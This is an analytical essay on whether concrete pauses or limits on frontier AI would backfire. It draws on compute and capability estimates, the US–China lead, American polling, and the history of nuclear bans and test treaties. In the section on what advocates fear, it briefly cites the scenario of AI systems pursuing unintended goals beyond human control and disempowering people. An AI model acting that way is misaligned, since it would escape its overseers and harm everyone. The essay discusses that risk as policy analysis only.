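# Turning a pause on frontier AI into specific rules: the risk of backfire and the nuclear-weapons comparison

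## What is the claim that every specific pause would backfire?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A pause on frontier AI is a halt, for a set or open-ended period, to building models more capable than existing ones. Pacing slows the arrival of more capable models without stopping it. A permanent ban goes further than a pause because it is not meant to end. By autumn 2026, the American developers Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all backed some kind of slowdown, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026).

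A law or treaty has to specify what it forbids, whom it binds and until when. Sceptics think the idea of pausing AI fails once someone tries to settle these details. A 2025 exchange on a web forum about AI safety shows their reasoning. One participant said that pausing AI was more popular than PauseAI, a volunteer campaign group. The participant doubted that anyone could found a more popular group that still achieved something, because its specific demands would put off many people who like the general idea. Another asked why a widely supported policy should be practically impossible to enact in any specific form. The reply was that banning nuclear weapons is exactly like this, because a ban would be great if universal and effective, but any specific version seems likely to "tilt the balance of power without accomplishing the ...".

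The claim that every specific pause would backfire is the strongest form of the sceptics' view, and the only form that would let a legislator reject all pauses without examining each one. It goes further than saying that backfire "seems likely". The conversation began with whether people would support a concrete programme, moved to whether anyone could enact one, and ended with what a concrete ban would do. These questions are separate, because a rule can lose half its supporters once it is written down and still work well. The nuclear comparison also combines two objections, that partial bans shift power and that they miss their aim, and a rule could have either fault without the other.

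### What advocates of a pause fear

Most proposals start from the fear that developers will build AI systems more capable than people, that the systems will pursue goals nobody intended, and that nobody will be able to stop them. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, sets out the case for restraint. Developers need time to make each generation of AI safe, and going slower gives them that time. If they build the next generation before they know how to keep it safe, everyone could die or be disempowered. Some opponents concede that such scenarios are realistic but still reject any serious slowdown, and Carlsmith says bluntly that their plan in those scenarios is to die. This argument won't persuade people who find loss of control far-fetched, and he sets their objection aside.

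Advocates also worry about misuse, such as AI helping people make biological weapons or attack computer systems, and about upheaval, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power. Carlsmith guesses that these other risks strengthen the case for restraint overall. Concentration of power complicates this case, because an international regime strong enough to hold AI back may itself put AI development under the control of very few people.

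### Training, inference and compute

Training creates a model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its outputs come close to what the developer wants. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A rule against training new models therefore still allows people to use existing ones.

A legal limit on pre-training alone would now miss most of the work of training a model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. In post-training, the developer improves it at chosen tasks, such as writing code that passes tests. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic use their combined compute. Post-training's share was about 5% in early 2024 and is projected to reach 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share falls from 67% to 7%.

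Compute means the chips AI needs and the calculations done on them. Engineers measure a training run in operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, and that xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, took about 3.5 × 10^26, nearly seventeen times as many. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that the main lesson of the last decade of AI is that more compute builds better models. This is also why lawmakers look to compute first. Advanced chips are physical goods from a very specific supply chain, which Carlsmith considers a significant source of leverage for anyone trying to restrain AI.

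Compute and capability are only loosely linked, though. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a ninetieth of Grok 3's total. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, R1 scores 139.3 and Grok 3 scores 138.7. R1 needed less training compute partly because of better methods and partly because it shifts computation to inference, when it works through problems at length. A compute cap therefore limits developers' use of compute more directly than it limits the capabilities they can build.

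### How far ahead the United States is

On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Those data end around December 2025, but more recent estimates are close to that average. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI comparison that put GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The same article suggests that the gap could reach nine months as Washington tightens the rules on renting chips abroad to Chinese firms, and as American companies obstruct distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another.

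These figures describe released models. American companies often keep their best systems in-house for months, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead. Tang Jie, chief scientist at the Chinese company Zhipu, said the gap may be widening because the United States has many unreleased models, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

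Plenty of coverage gives the opposite impression. In September 2026, an ABC News wire story, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), reported that China was closing the gap. El Financiero described Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot, as practically equal to Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record.

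Percentages like these depend almost entirely on which index is used. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, a difference of about 5%. Tom's Hardware reports a 28% difference on the index from the firm Artificial Analysis, with 65 points for the leading American model and 47 for the leading Chinese one. The 5% gap on Epoch AI's index amounts to about eight months, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached 144.0 in spring 2025. Months are the better unit for judging a pause, because a pause is also measured in months.

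The source of the lead matters as much as its length. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. China's share would be smaller if export controls stopped all smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of all Chinese compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

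ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, a think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. IFP expects a lead of about 13 months based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, and it estimates that distillation closes about half of that gap. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader, because followers also copy proven methods and buy older training data cheaply. Without drafting, Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind. Their progress therefore depends partly on American progress, which complicates any forecast that assumes China would continue at the same rate while the United States paused.

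### The argument as premises

The sceptics' argument can now go into steps:

1. A universal and effective halt to frontier AI would be desirable.
2. No such halt is on offer.
3. Every version on offer binds some actors and leaves others free.
4. A rule that binds only some actors shifts power to the others.
5. So every version on offer does harm.

Whether a universal halt would be desirable depends partly on how one values a lower risk of catastrophe against delayed benefits. It also depends on how likely catastrophe is, which nobody can currently measure. Carlsmith thinks the case for an idealised form of restraint is quite strong. Many sceptics grant this too, at least for the sake of argument, but object to the forms that restraint would take in practice.

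The claim that no such halt is on offer is an empirical one about politics, and for late 2026 it looks right. El Financiero found that neither the Trump administration nor Beijing was inclined to slow down. But such claims can go out of date quickly, and whether they are true depends partly on how many people repeat them. Connor Leahy and Gabe, two advocates of a stop, complain that many researchers, investors and politicians told them a halt would be great but infeasible, then promoted only what seemed feasible and chose their public words to match. If enough people do this, a legislator may never learn that they would have preferred a halt. Carlsmith allows that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world.

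Anyone can check whom a rule binds by reading its text. A law on companies in one country leaves rivals elsewhere free, whereas a treaty between the main rivals binds them. With a treaty, the greater worry is that a rival will cheat.

The claim about shifting power is also empirical, and the size of the shift matters more than its direction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in an essay Qian quotes that democracies can slow down by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, but that if they slow by more, the other side pulls ahead. On this view, a rule may use up part of the lead and still be safe. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before any slowdown how large would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies Qian examined implied only that larger is better. This is a real weakness in the sceptical case as people usually make it, because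 if no lead is ever enough, every rule fails the test, whatever its terms.

The largest gap in the argument is the step from a shift of power to the conclusion that a rule would backfire. A shift of power is a harm only if the actors who gain are worse or more reckless than those who lose, and it makes a rule harmful overall only if it outweighs the danger the rule removes. Anthropic has argued that a shift towards China would be very bad, because the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents, hack foreign governments and strengthen its army. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so its argument should be checked, but not dismissed for that reason. Even if the argument is right, the harm has to be weighed against the time a rule gains for safety work. That time differs from rule to rule, so the sceptic has to show the harm for each rule separately.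 For example, a good argument against an American halt that leaves China free to continue gives very little reason to reject a limit that binds both countries.

### Failing, costing something and backfiring

People on both sides tend to run together results that a legislator would want to keep apart.

A rule fails as a pause when it leaves the danger roughly unchanged. Suppose a government makes companies test each finished model for six months before release. The tests may catch faults, but the companies keep building in the meantime, so ChinaTalk does not count such delays as pacing. Although the rule fails as a pause, it need not help China, because Chinese developers also have to wait six more months to learn from each new model.

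A rule can instead work while giving up some of the American lead. ChinaTalk's example is a limit on the inputs of American companies, such as their compute or their use of AI to automate AI research. It expects such a limit to use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the one before. If the sixteenfold advantage described above is worth 13 months, and each of its four doublings is worth the same, then halving American compute would shorten the lead by roughly three months. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how much safer the slower pace makes everyone.

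A rule backfires when it raises the danger it was meant to lower, compared with having no rule. No country has halted frontier AI on its own, so the example has to be hypothetical. Carlsmith offers a toy model in which two countries race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The chance of human extinction is 50% if the first country wins and 60% if its rival wins. Suppose the first country would win four races in five. Without any rule, the chance of extinction is then 52%. A law that stops only the first country's companies would let the rival win, raising that chance to 60%.

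If we swap the two risks, so that the rival is the more careful builder, the same law lowers the danger from 58% to 50%. The law and the shift of power are the same in both cases. The result depends on which side we believe would build more safely, and on the model's assumption that the rival's own risk stays fixed when its competitor stops. If the rival had been relying on its competitor's progress, it would slow down too, and its engineers would have longer to learn how to control what they were building.

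## Does support for a pause survive once a rule is written down?

AP-NORC, a polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 US adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Of these, 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27% thought the pace was about right (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

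Other pollsters got similar results earlier in the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May. In a January Fox News poll, six in ten registered voters said the use of AI was moving too fast.

A pause would restrict the development of AI but not its use. A parent worried about chatbots in schools and an engineer worried about superintelligence can both say that AI is moving too fast without committing themselves to a law, and a pause would address the engineer's worry far more than the parent's.

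Support may also depend on which politicians oppose the rule. In YouGov's poll from around 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%, a gap of 22 points rather than five. The two firms asked different questions, so the wider gap is weak evidence that opinion moved. But some Republicans may be following President Trump, who has argued against slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. A concrete bill would give party leaders a specific proposal to oppose.

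### Questions that name a rival, a cost or a rule

The answers become harder to turn into law once China comes up. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026. Americans wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both wishes can be met if China slows down too, or if the United States slows by less than its lead of roughly seven months, but not if the United States halts for a long time while China continues. Very few Americans wanted AI development to stop completely, but a pause is narrower than a complete stop, so this result is less damaging to the case for a pause than it looks.

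AP-NORC asked people how important various goals should be for the government. About eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China. This is encouraging for advocates, but people could rate both goals highly, and many probably did, so the ratings don't show which goal they would give up.

In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that advocates caution, polled 1,040 Americans. According to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. However, the question described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Very few people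 would oppose that, so the result doesn't show whether they would let China take the lead.

Another question in the same poll came closer to a real policy. Half the voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Only 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. The more popular option restrains every country, so a sceptic who objects only to one-sided rules could have chosen it too. Although he wants more caution himself, the institute's director, Daniel Colson, concluded that voters did not see stopping AI development as an option.

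Pollsters have mostly asked about mild downsides of caution. In a May 2025 survey of 2,123 adults, 77% wanted businesses to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025). The other 23% favoured rapid progress despite possible errors, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). The downside of caution in that question was slower progress, which people who already think AI is moving too fast might count as a benefit. A harder question would mention a delayed medical treatment or a Chinese lead in AI.

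Naming a measure can reduce support without creating much opposition. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) covers an earlier YouGov survey of 1,001 people, conducted for the AI Policy Institute in July 2023. In that survey, 72% preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up, while 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% did not. The named measure had 16 points less support than the general aim, but only six points more opposition. The share who took neither side rose from 20% to 30%, and a campaign could still win many of those people over.

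A more concrete proposal is sometimes more popular. Another group of researchers estimated that 51% of Americans supported a pause on AI research and 25% opposed it, but that 70% wanted regulation like that of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Americans know roughly what that agency does, but fewer can picture a pause on AI research, which also sounds more drastic.

Data centres, the buildings that house AI's chips, are the clearest case of a specific target with majority opposition. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October 2026. In the poll, 66% opposed building new data centres in the United States and 30% supported it, while 72% opposed one in their own community. The national majority against construction is as large as the majority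 that thinks AI is developing too fast. Someone can oppose construction without supporting a law against it, but two-thirds of the same sample also said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI.

Only 33% in that poll saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, so at least half of the majority who oppose new data centres do not share the main worry of pause advocates. Many more saw a high risk of hacking (73%) or heavy job losses (65%). A halt to data-centre building could therefore win votes from people who have no interest in pausing frontier AI, and who would have little reason to insist that legislators write the halt so that it slows frontier AI.

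All these polls are American, and a shared pause would need other governments to agree. A February 2023 study by the consultancy KPMG, cited by Axios, found that 71% of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation was necessary. Confidence that the government could regulate AI was 86% in China, 49% in the United States and 45% in Britain. These confidence figures measure faith in regulators, not support for a pause, and people in China may hesitate to criticise their government to a pollster. The Chinese government's willingness to sign a treaty probably depends far less on public opinion than the US government's does.

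### What prominent supporters have asked for

A public statement can keep a broad coalition together by leaving the details open. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The statement is more specific than most about when the ban would end, but it doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree.

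It also leaves open which training runs count as developing superintelligence, and whether one country should stop if the others refuse. Someone could sign it and still oppose a pause on frontier AI because they expect the next few generations of models to fall well short of superintelligence. Another signatory might think the ban has to begin now because nobody can tell in advance which model will reach superintelligence. These two signatories share a long-term goal but would take opposite sides on almost any bill this year.

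Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* sets out more of a plan. It proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could do alone. Evaluators may find dangers that justify slowing down, but their presence alone doesn't slow anyone. The steps that would directly change the pace need competitors and foreign governments to agree.

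On its own, the word "pacing" can mean a delay of a few weeks or several years, so people who want either can use it sincerely. Employees of AI companies used it in the title of their July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. By October, the most concrete result in Washington was much weaker. The Pulse of NH reports that Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", met technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

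### How a unanimous wish can produce no rule

Voters who all want a pause can still reject every rule proposed to create one, without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that of 100 such voters, 40 will accept only a treaty that binds China, 35 only a halt to data-centre building, and 25 only a compute cap. If the legislature puts each rule to a vote against having no rule at all, the treaty loses by 40 votes to 60, the data-centre halt by 35 to 65, and the compute cap by 25 to 75.

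If the 25 who prefer a compute cap accept the treaty as their second choice, it passes by 65 votes to 35. It would still pass if far fewer of them accepted it.

| Rule | Voters who want it most | Others who must accept it for 51 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty that binds China | 40 | 11 of 60 |
| Halt to data-centre building | 35 | 16 of 65 |
| Compute cap | 25 | 26 of 75 |

To show that no specific version of a pause can win, the sceptic therefore has to show that most voters would prefer no rule to any version other than their own. Showing that each version is most people's second or third preference isn't enough, because this is true of nearly every law that passes.

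Some voters would have good reason to reject a rule that isn't their first choice. Someone who wants a treaty because they fear a Chinese lead may believe that a one-sided American halt on data centres is worse than doing nothing. A voter who prefers the data-centre halt has no similar reason to reject the treaty, unless they expect China to cheat or care mainly about construction near their home. Supporters of the halt should therefore be more willing to accept the treaty than treaty supporters are to accept the halt, but American voters can't enact a treaty by themselves.

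Second choices also give power to whoever decides what comes to a vote. If the 25 would accept either of the other rules, the treaty would beat having no rule by 65 to 35, and the data-centre halt would beat it by 60 to 40. The legislature could pass whichever one its leaders put forward. A company that opposed both could try to prolong the argument over which is better.

Real polls show how much depends on the form of the question. In a poll published by December 2025, Fox News found majorities in favour of caution but no agreement on who should oversee AI. The industry itself got 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. The AI Policy Institute's 2023 survey had asked about a federal agency on its own, and 56% supported it. The comparison is loose, because the polls are more than two years apart and a federal agency wasn't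 one of the main choices in the later one. Still, people who are split over their favourite overseer may accept the same compromise, which a poll can't show if it asks only for favourites.

A better poll would describe one rule at a time, including whom it binds and its downsides, and ask whether people prefer it to no rule. It would then ask the same question about a version in which China does not pause. The results would be much better evidence of whether a pause could pass than another poll on whether AI is moving too fast.

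### How deep the support goes

Even majority support for a specific rule may be shallow. Critics of the pause movement point out that almost half of American adults have told pollsters they support a ban on factory farming, yet most of them still buy animal products and no such ban is close to passing. On this view, people agree with an idea that sounds worthy because agreeing requires nothing of them, and a legislator who trusts the poll will find that the support is weak once meat prices rise.

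The comparison probably makes support for a pause look weaker than it is. When other researchers repeated the farming survey, support for the ban fell by well over half, to close to 15%. They also asked about a pause on AI research, using more neutral wording than YouGov, and found 51% support, seven to ten points below YouGov's 58% to 61%. One likely reason for the smaller drop is that a pause would let people keep the AI they already use, whereas a farming ban would change what most people eat. The researchers also checked whether people were giving the answer they thought respectable, and found no sign of it on AI.

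That only shows that people mean what they say. A legislator also wants to know whether they will vote on it, since a voter can sincerely favour a pause and still choose a candidate for other reasons. The Los Angeles Times reports that data centres have become prominent in major races before the November midterm elections, so part of the AI debate clearly moves votes. It is less clear that a limit on training runs would. Trust is also low. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well, and in Fox News' January poll, 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it, so some people who want a pause will doubt any government that offers to run one.

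Advocates reply that a movement doesn't need to agree on one text. Ten or more groups could press for different versions, all meant to slow the pace, and legislators could pass a compromise that most of the groups would accept. Groups with extreme demands may also help moderate ones. Extinction Rebellion, a British climate movement, demanded that the country reach net-zero emissions by 2025, and some advocates credit such demands with making the government's 2050 target look moderate. It's hard to know how much the protests contributed, since that target had other supporters. The American campaign for a nuclear freeze in the 1980s also won wide public support for a simple demand.

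This reply seems right about how laws pass, but it depends on the groups eventually settling for each other's versions. Some of PauseAI's critics withhold support because they think its demands are indefensible. One of them objected to a proposal on PauseAI's website requiring approval to train models above roughly a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a size he said he could train himself. Groups that attack each other's proposals in public make it harder for their followers to accept a compromise.

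Some advocates worry more about the compromise. If a weak law passes, many voters may conclude that the government has dealt with the danger, and the pressure for a stronger law could fade. When a broad majority wants to slow down, a company would then benefit from supporting the mildest law proposed.

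## What did bans and limits on nuclear weapons achieve?

Governments have been drafting specific bans and limits on nuclear weapons since 1946, and the results are a fair test of the sceptics' comparison. If the comparison holds, every written version should have shifted power between rivals without achieving its aim. Several agreements did miss their aim, or met it while the competition moved elsewhere, but large shifts of power are much harder to find.

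Any judgment of what these agreements achieved rests partly on a guess about what would have happened without them. That guess is fairly easy to make for radioactive fallout but very hard for the number of countries with nuclear weapons.

### Two plans for a total ban

In early 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, sent the government a plan for international control. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and four other consultants had drawn it up. They thought inspection alone would never be enough, so they wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and thorium and to run every plant that could make bomb material.

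Bernard Baruch, a financier, adapted the plan and presented it to the United Nations on 14 June. Under his version, the Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains, any country that had its own enrichment plant, which concentrates uranium for reactors or bombs, would be in clear violation. Inspectors wouldn't have to work out what the plant was for.

*The Baruch Plan* (1946), Atomic Archive's text of Baruch's speech, also required a working system of control first, with punishments that no great power could veto. Only then would the United States stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its knowledge of how to build them.

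Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. Countries would renounce atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Enforcement would come later, each country's own laws would set the penalties, and the great powers would keep their veto.

The Baruch and Gromyko plans would both have ended with no country having the bomb, but they differed in who would be ahead if the deal broke down halfway. Baruch wanted Soviet uranium surveyed first, while the Americans still had their bombs and could walk away having lost very little. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check whether Soviet scientists had stopped work on theirs. The United States would still have had experienced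 engineers, but its lead would have shrunk to a head start in building new bombs.

American officials had tried to estimate that head start. In 1944 two of the government's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, thought other countries could catch up within four years. The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Acheson, 1946) estimated that a well-equipped country might build atomic weapons in five years, and that the first round of disclosures could shorten this by as much as a year. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

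To make a breakdown of the system less dangerous, the consultants proposed that the authority spread its plants across many countries, so that each side would be left with a similar share. But Baruch pointed out that a government that seized one of these plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Spreading the plants therefore cut the warning time from several years to one year at most.

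Both plans proposed a universal ban, but either would have favoured one side before the ban was fully in place. They don't fit the sceptics' view that a universal ban is fine and only partial bans shift power.

A different order might have avoided this. Bush had suggested in November 1945 that countries start by exchanging scientific information, then gradually add inspections, and that the Americans convert their bombs to peaceful uses last. The Soviet position also moved, at least on paper. Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies in November 1946. By January 1952 his diplomats were suggesting that the ban and the controls take effect together, according to an American chronology in an archive run by ICAAD, a human rights group. Under that proposal, though, the controllers could not interfere in any country's domestic affairs.

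Stalin probably would not have accepted any order. He had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's personal files, quotes Gromyko's conclusion forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that President Truman wouldn't either. At the time, a Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

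At the end of December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The United States and the Soviet Union had both kept working on nuclear weapons throughout the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe put the number of bombs at fewer than 20 in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

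In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a ban on nuclear weapons, but neither plan took effect. Sceptics can fairly cite this as evidence that rivals who distrust each other struggle to agree on a total ban, but not that a ban in force would backfire, since there never was one.

### The prohibition treaty of 2017

In 2017 a large group of countries without nuclear weapons wrote a total ban without waiting for the countries that had them. Article 1 of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), commits each party never to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons. By November 2026, 101 of the world's 197 states had signed or joined the treaty, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026).

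None of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. They are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine boycotted the treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026.

A nuclear-armed country that joined the treaty would have to take its weapons out of operation immediately and submit a plan for destroying them within 60 days. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* notes that the drafters left the choice of a body to verify the destruction for later. This order of steps is close to Gromyko's, but his ban was to apply to all the main powers together. A country that joined this treaty today would face the further difficulty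 of disarming while its rivals stayed armed.

The sceptics' argument therefore describes well what would happen to the first nuclear-armed country to join the treaty. None has joined, so the treaty hasn't shifted the balance. It binds countries that had no nuclear weapons, nearly all of which had already promised under an older treaty not to get any. It has failed so far, in that the danger is roughly unchanged. UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026) reports a warning from the president of the General Assembly that more than 12,000 warheads remain and that the total is likely to grow.

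According to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, opponents see the ban as divisive and fear it could undermine the older Non-Proliferation Treaty. Undermining that treaty would count as backfire, but no country has left it in favour of the ban.

Supporters hope the ban will make nuclear weapons as disreputable as chemical and biological ones, which could take decades. Melissa Parke, who leads the main campaign for the treaty, said the 2026 conference had already influenced the nuclear powers. She pointed to Britain opening an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before and France widening its compensation law that week. Veterans in both countries had long been campaigning, so the conference probably affected the timing more than the decisions.

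### Stopping nuclear tests

Engineers find it hard to trust a new kind of bomb without testing it, so a test ban slows the development of new designs but leaves existing weapons in place. In the 1950s, a ban also appealed to people who cared little about arms control but worried about radioactive fallout in their children's milk.

In the first attempt, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing while they negotiated, with no treaty and no inspectors. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* dates this moratorium from November 1958 to September 1961. France had made no such promise and tested its first bomb in February 1960.

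On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing. An official American chronology, also in the ICAAD archive, lists Soviet explosions of an estimated 30 and 50 megatons that October. The larger was more than 3,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A series on this scale takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists almost certainly began preparing while the moratorium was still in force. President Kennedy ordered underground tests within days, but the United States didn't test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

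The Soviet Union therefore gained a head start of about eight months in atmospheric testing. This didn't change which country was stronger, because the American stockpile was still several times larger. The United States might well have ended the moratorium itself. The National Security Archive (2003) describes pressure on Eisenhower and Kennedy to resume testing for small battlefield weapons.

The 1958–61 moratorium on nuclear testing postponed tests that the United States and the Soviet Union still wanted to carry out, and they caught up as soon as it ended. By the usual tally, the world's nuclear powers carried out 116 tests in 1958, none in 1959 and three in 1960, all French. They then carried out 71 in 1961 and 178 in 1962, the highest total of any year. Over the whole period from 1959 to 1962, they averaged 63 tests a year, slightly more than the 55 they carried out in 1957.

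#### Three inspections or seven

While these talks went on, negotiators were trying to agree on a permanent ban on all tests. Underground explosions were the obstacle because seismologists could not always tell a small one from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

The United States and the Soviet Union haggled for years over the number of inspections. According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Americans suggested 20 a year in 1960, and the Soviets countered with three. In November 1961 the Soviets stopped accepting any inspections, saying the West only wanted to send spies. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and the Soviets said they might accept two or three.

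A misunderstanding made the gap harder to close. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, believed that the American ambassador Arthur Dean had hinted at two to four inspections. Kennedy wrote to him that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten, already down from the 12 to 20 the Americans had demanded earlier. According to Dean's account in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, a Soviet deputy minister had asked whether the Americans could accept two or three. Khrushchev may have thought he was agreeing to an American offer, and then found the Americans asking for more.

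War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. As a made-up example, suppose instruments picked up 70 ambiguous tremors in a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. They would have a 68% chance of reaching at least one secret test with seven visits, and a 37% chance with three. If there was only one secret test, the chances would be 10% and 4%. The difference mattered, but even three visits a year would have made a long programme of secret tests risky.

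Both governments had other reasons to hold out. Soviet leaders had greatly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons they could deliver, and inspectors might have exposed this. In Washington, opponents of a ban claimed that Soviet engineers could muffle an underground explosion by a factor of 300 by setting it off in a huge, deep cavern. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, consider this claim exaggerated. All three are physicists who had long supported a ban and later took part in the effort to monitor tests.

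Negotiators got past the impasse by leaving underground tests out of the ban. In September 1961, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had offered to ban only atmospheric tests, which other countries could detect without inspections. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Moscow, which had just resumed such tests, rejected the offer as too little. In August 1963, after finishing its big test series, Moscow signed a very similar treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in outer space.

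#### Less fallout, more tests

The 1963 treaty largely solved the fallout problem. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's annual dose from fallout peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and had dropped to about 0.005 by 2000. France and China never signed. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, but their tests were few enough that fallout still declined.

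The treaty did very little to slow the development of new weapons. The nuclear powers have carried out more than 2,000 tests, roughly three-quarters of them underground, and the United States alone carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Kennedy had promised his military chiefs an active underground testing programme to win their support. The shift to underground testing was therefore one of the concessions that got the treaty through the Senate, and anyone who followed the debate could have foreseen it.

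This treaty met one of its aims in full and missed another. Neither superpower gained much on the other, since both could keep testing underground, so the sceptics' comparison doesn't fit the treaty.

#### A pause by one side

In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, halted Soviet nuclear tests, and he extended the halt through 1986. President Reagan declined to join, and American tests continued. It is hard to find any sign that the United States gained a military advantage from this one-sided pause, the kind that sceptics warn about. The Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of warheads with designs that its engineers had already tested, and it resumed testing in early 1987.

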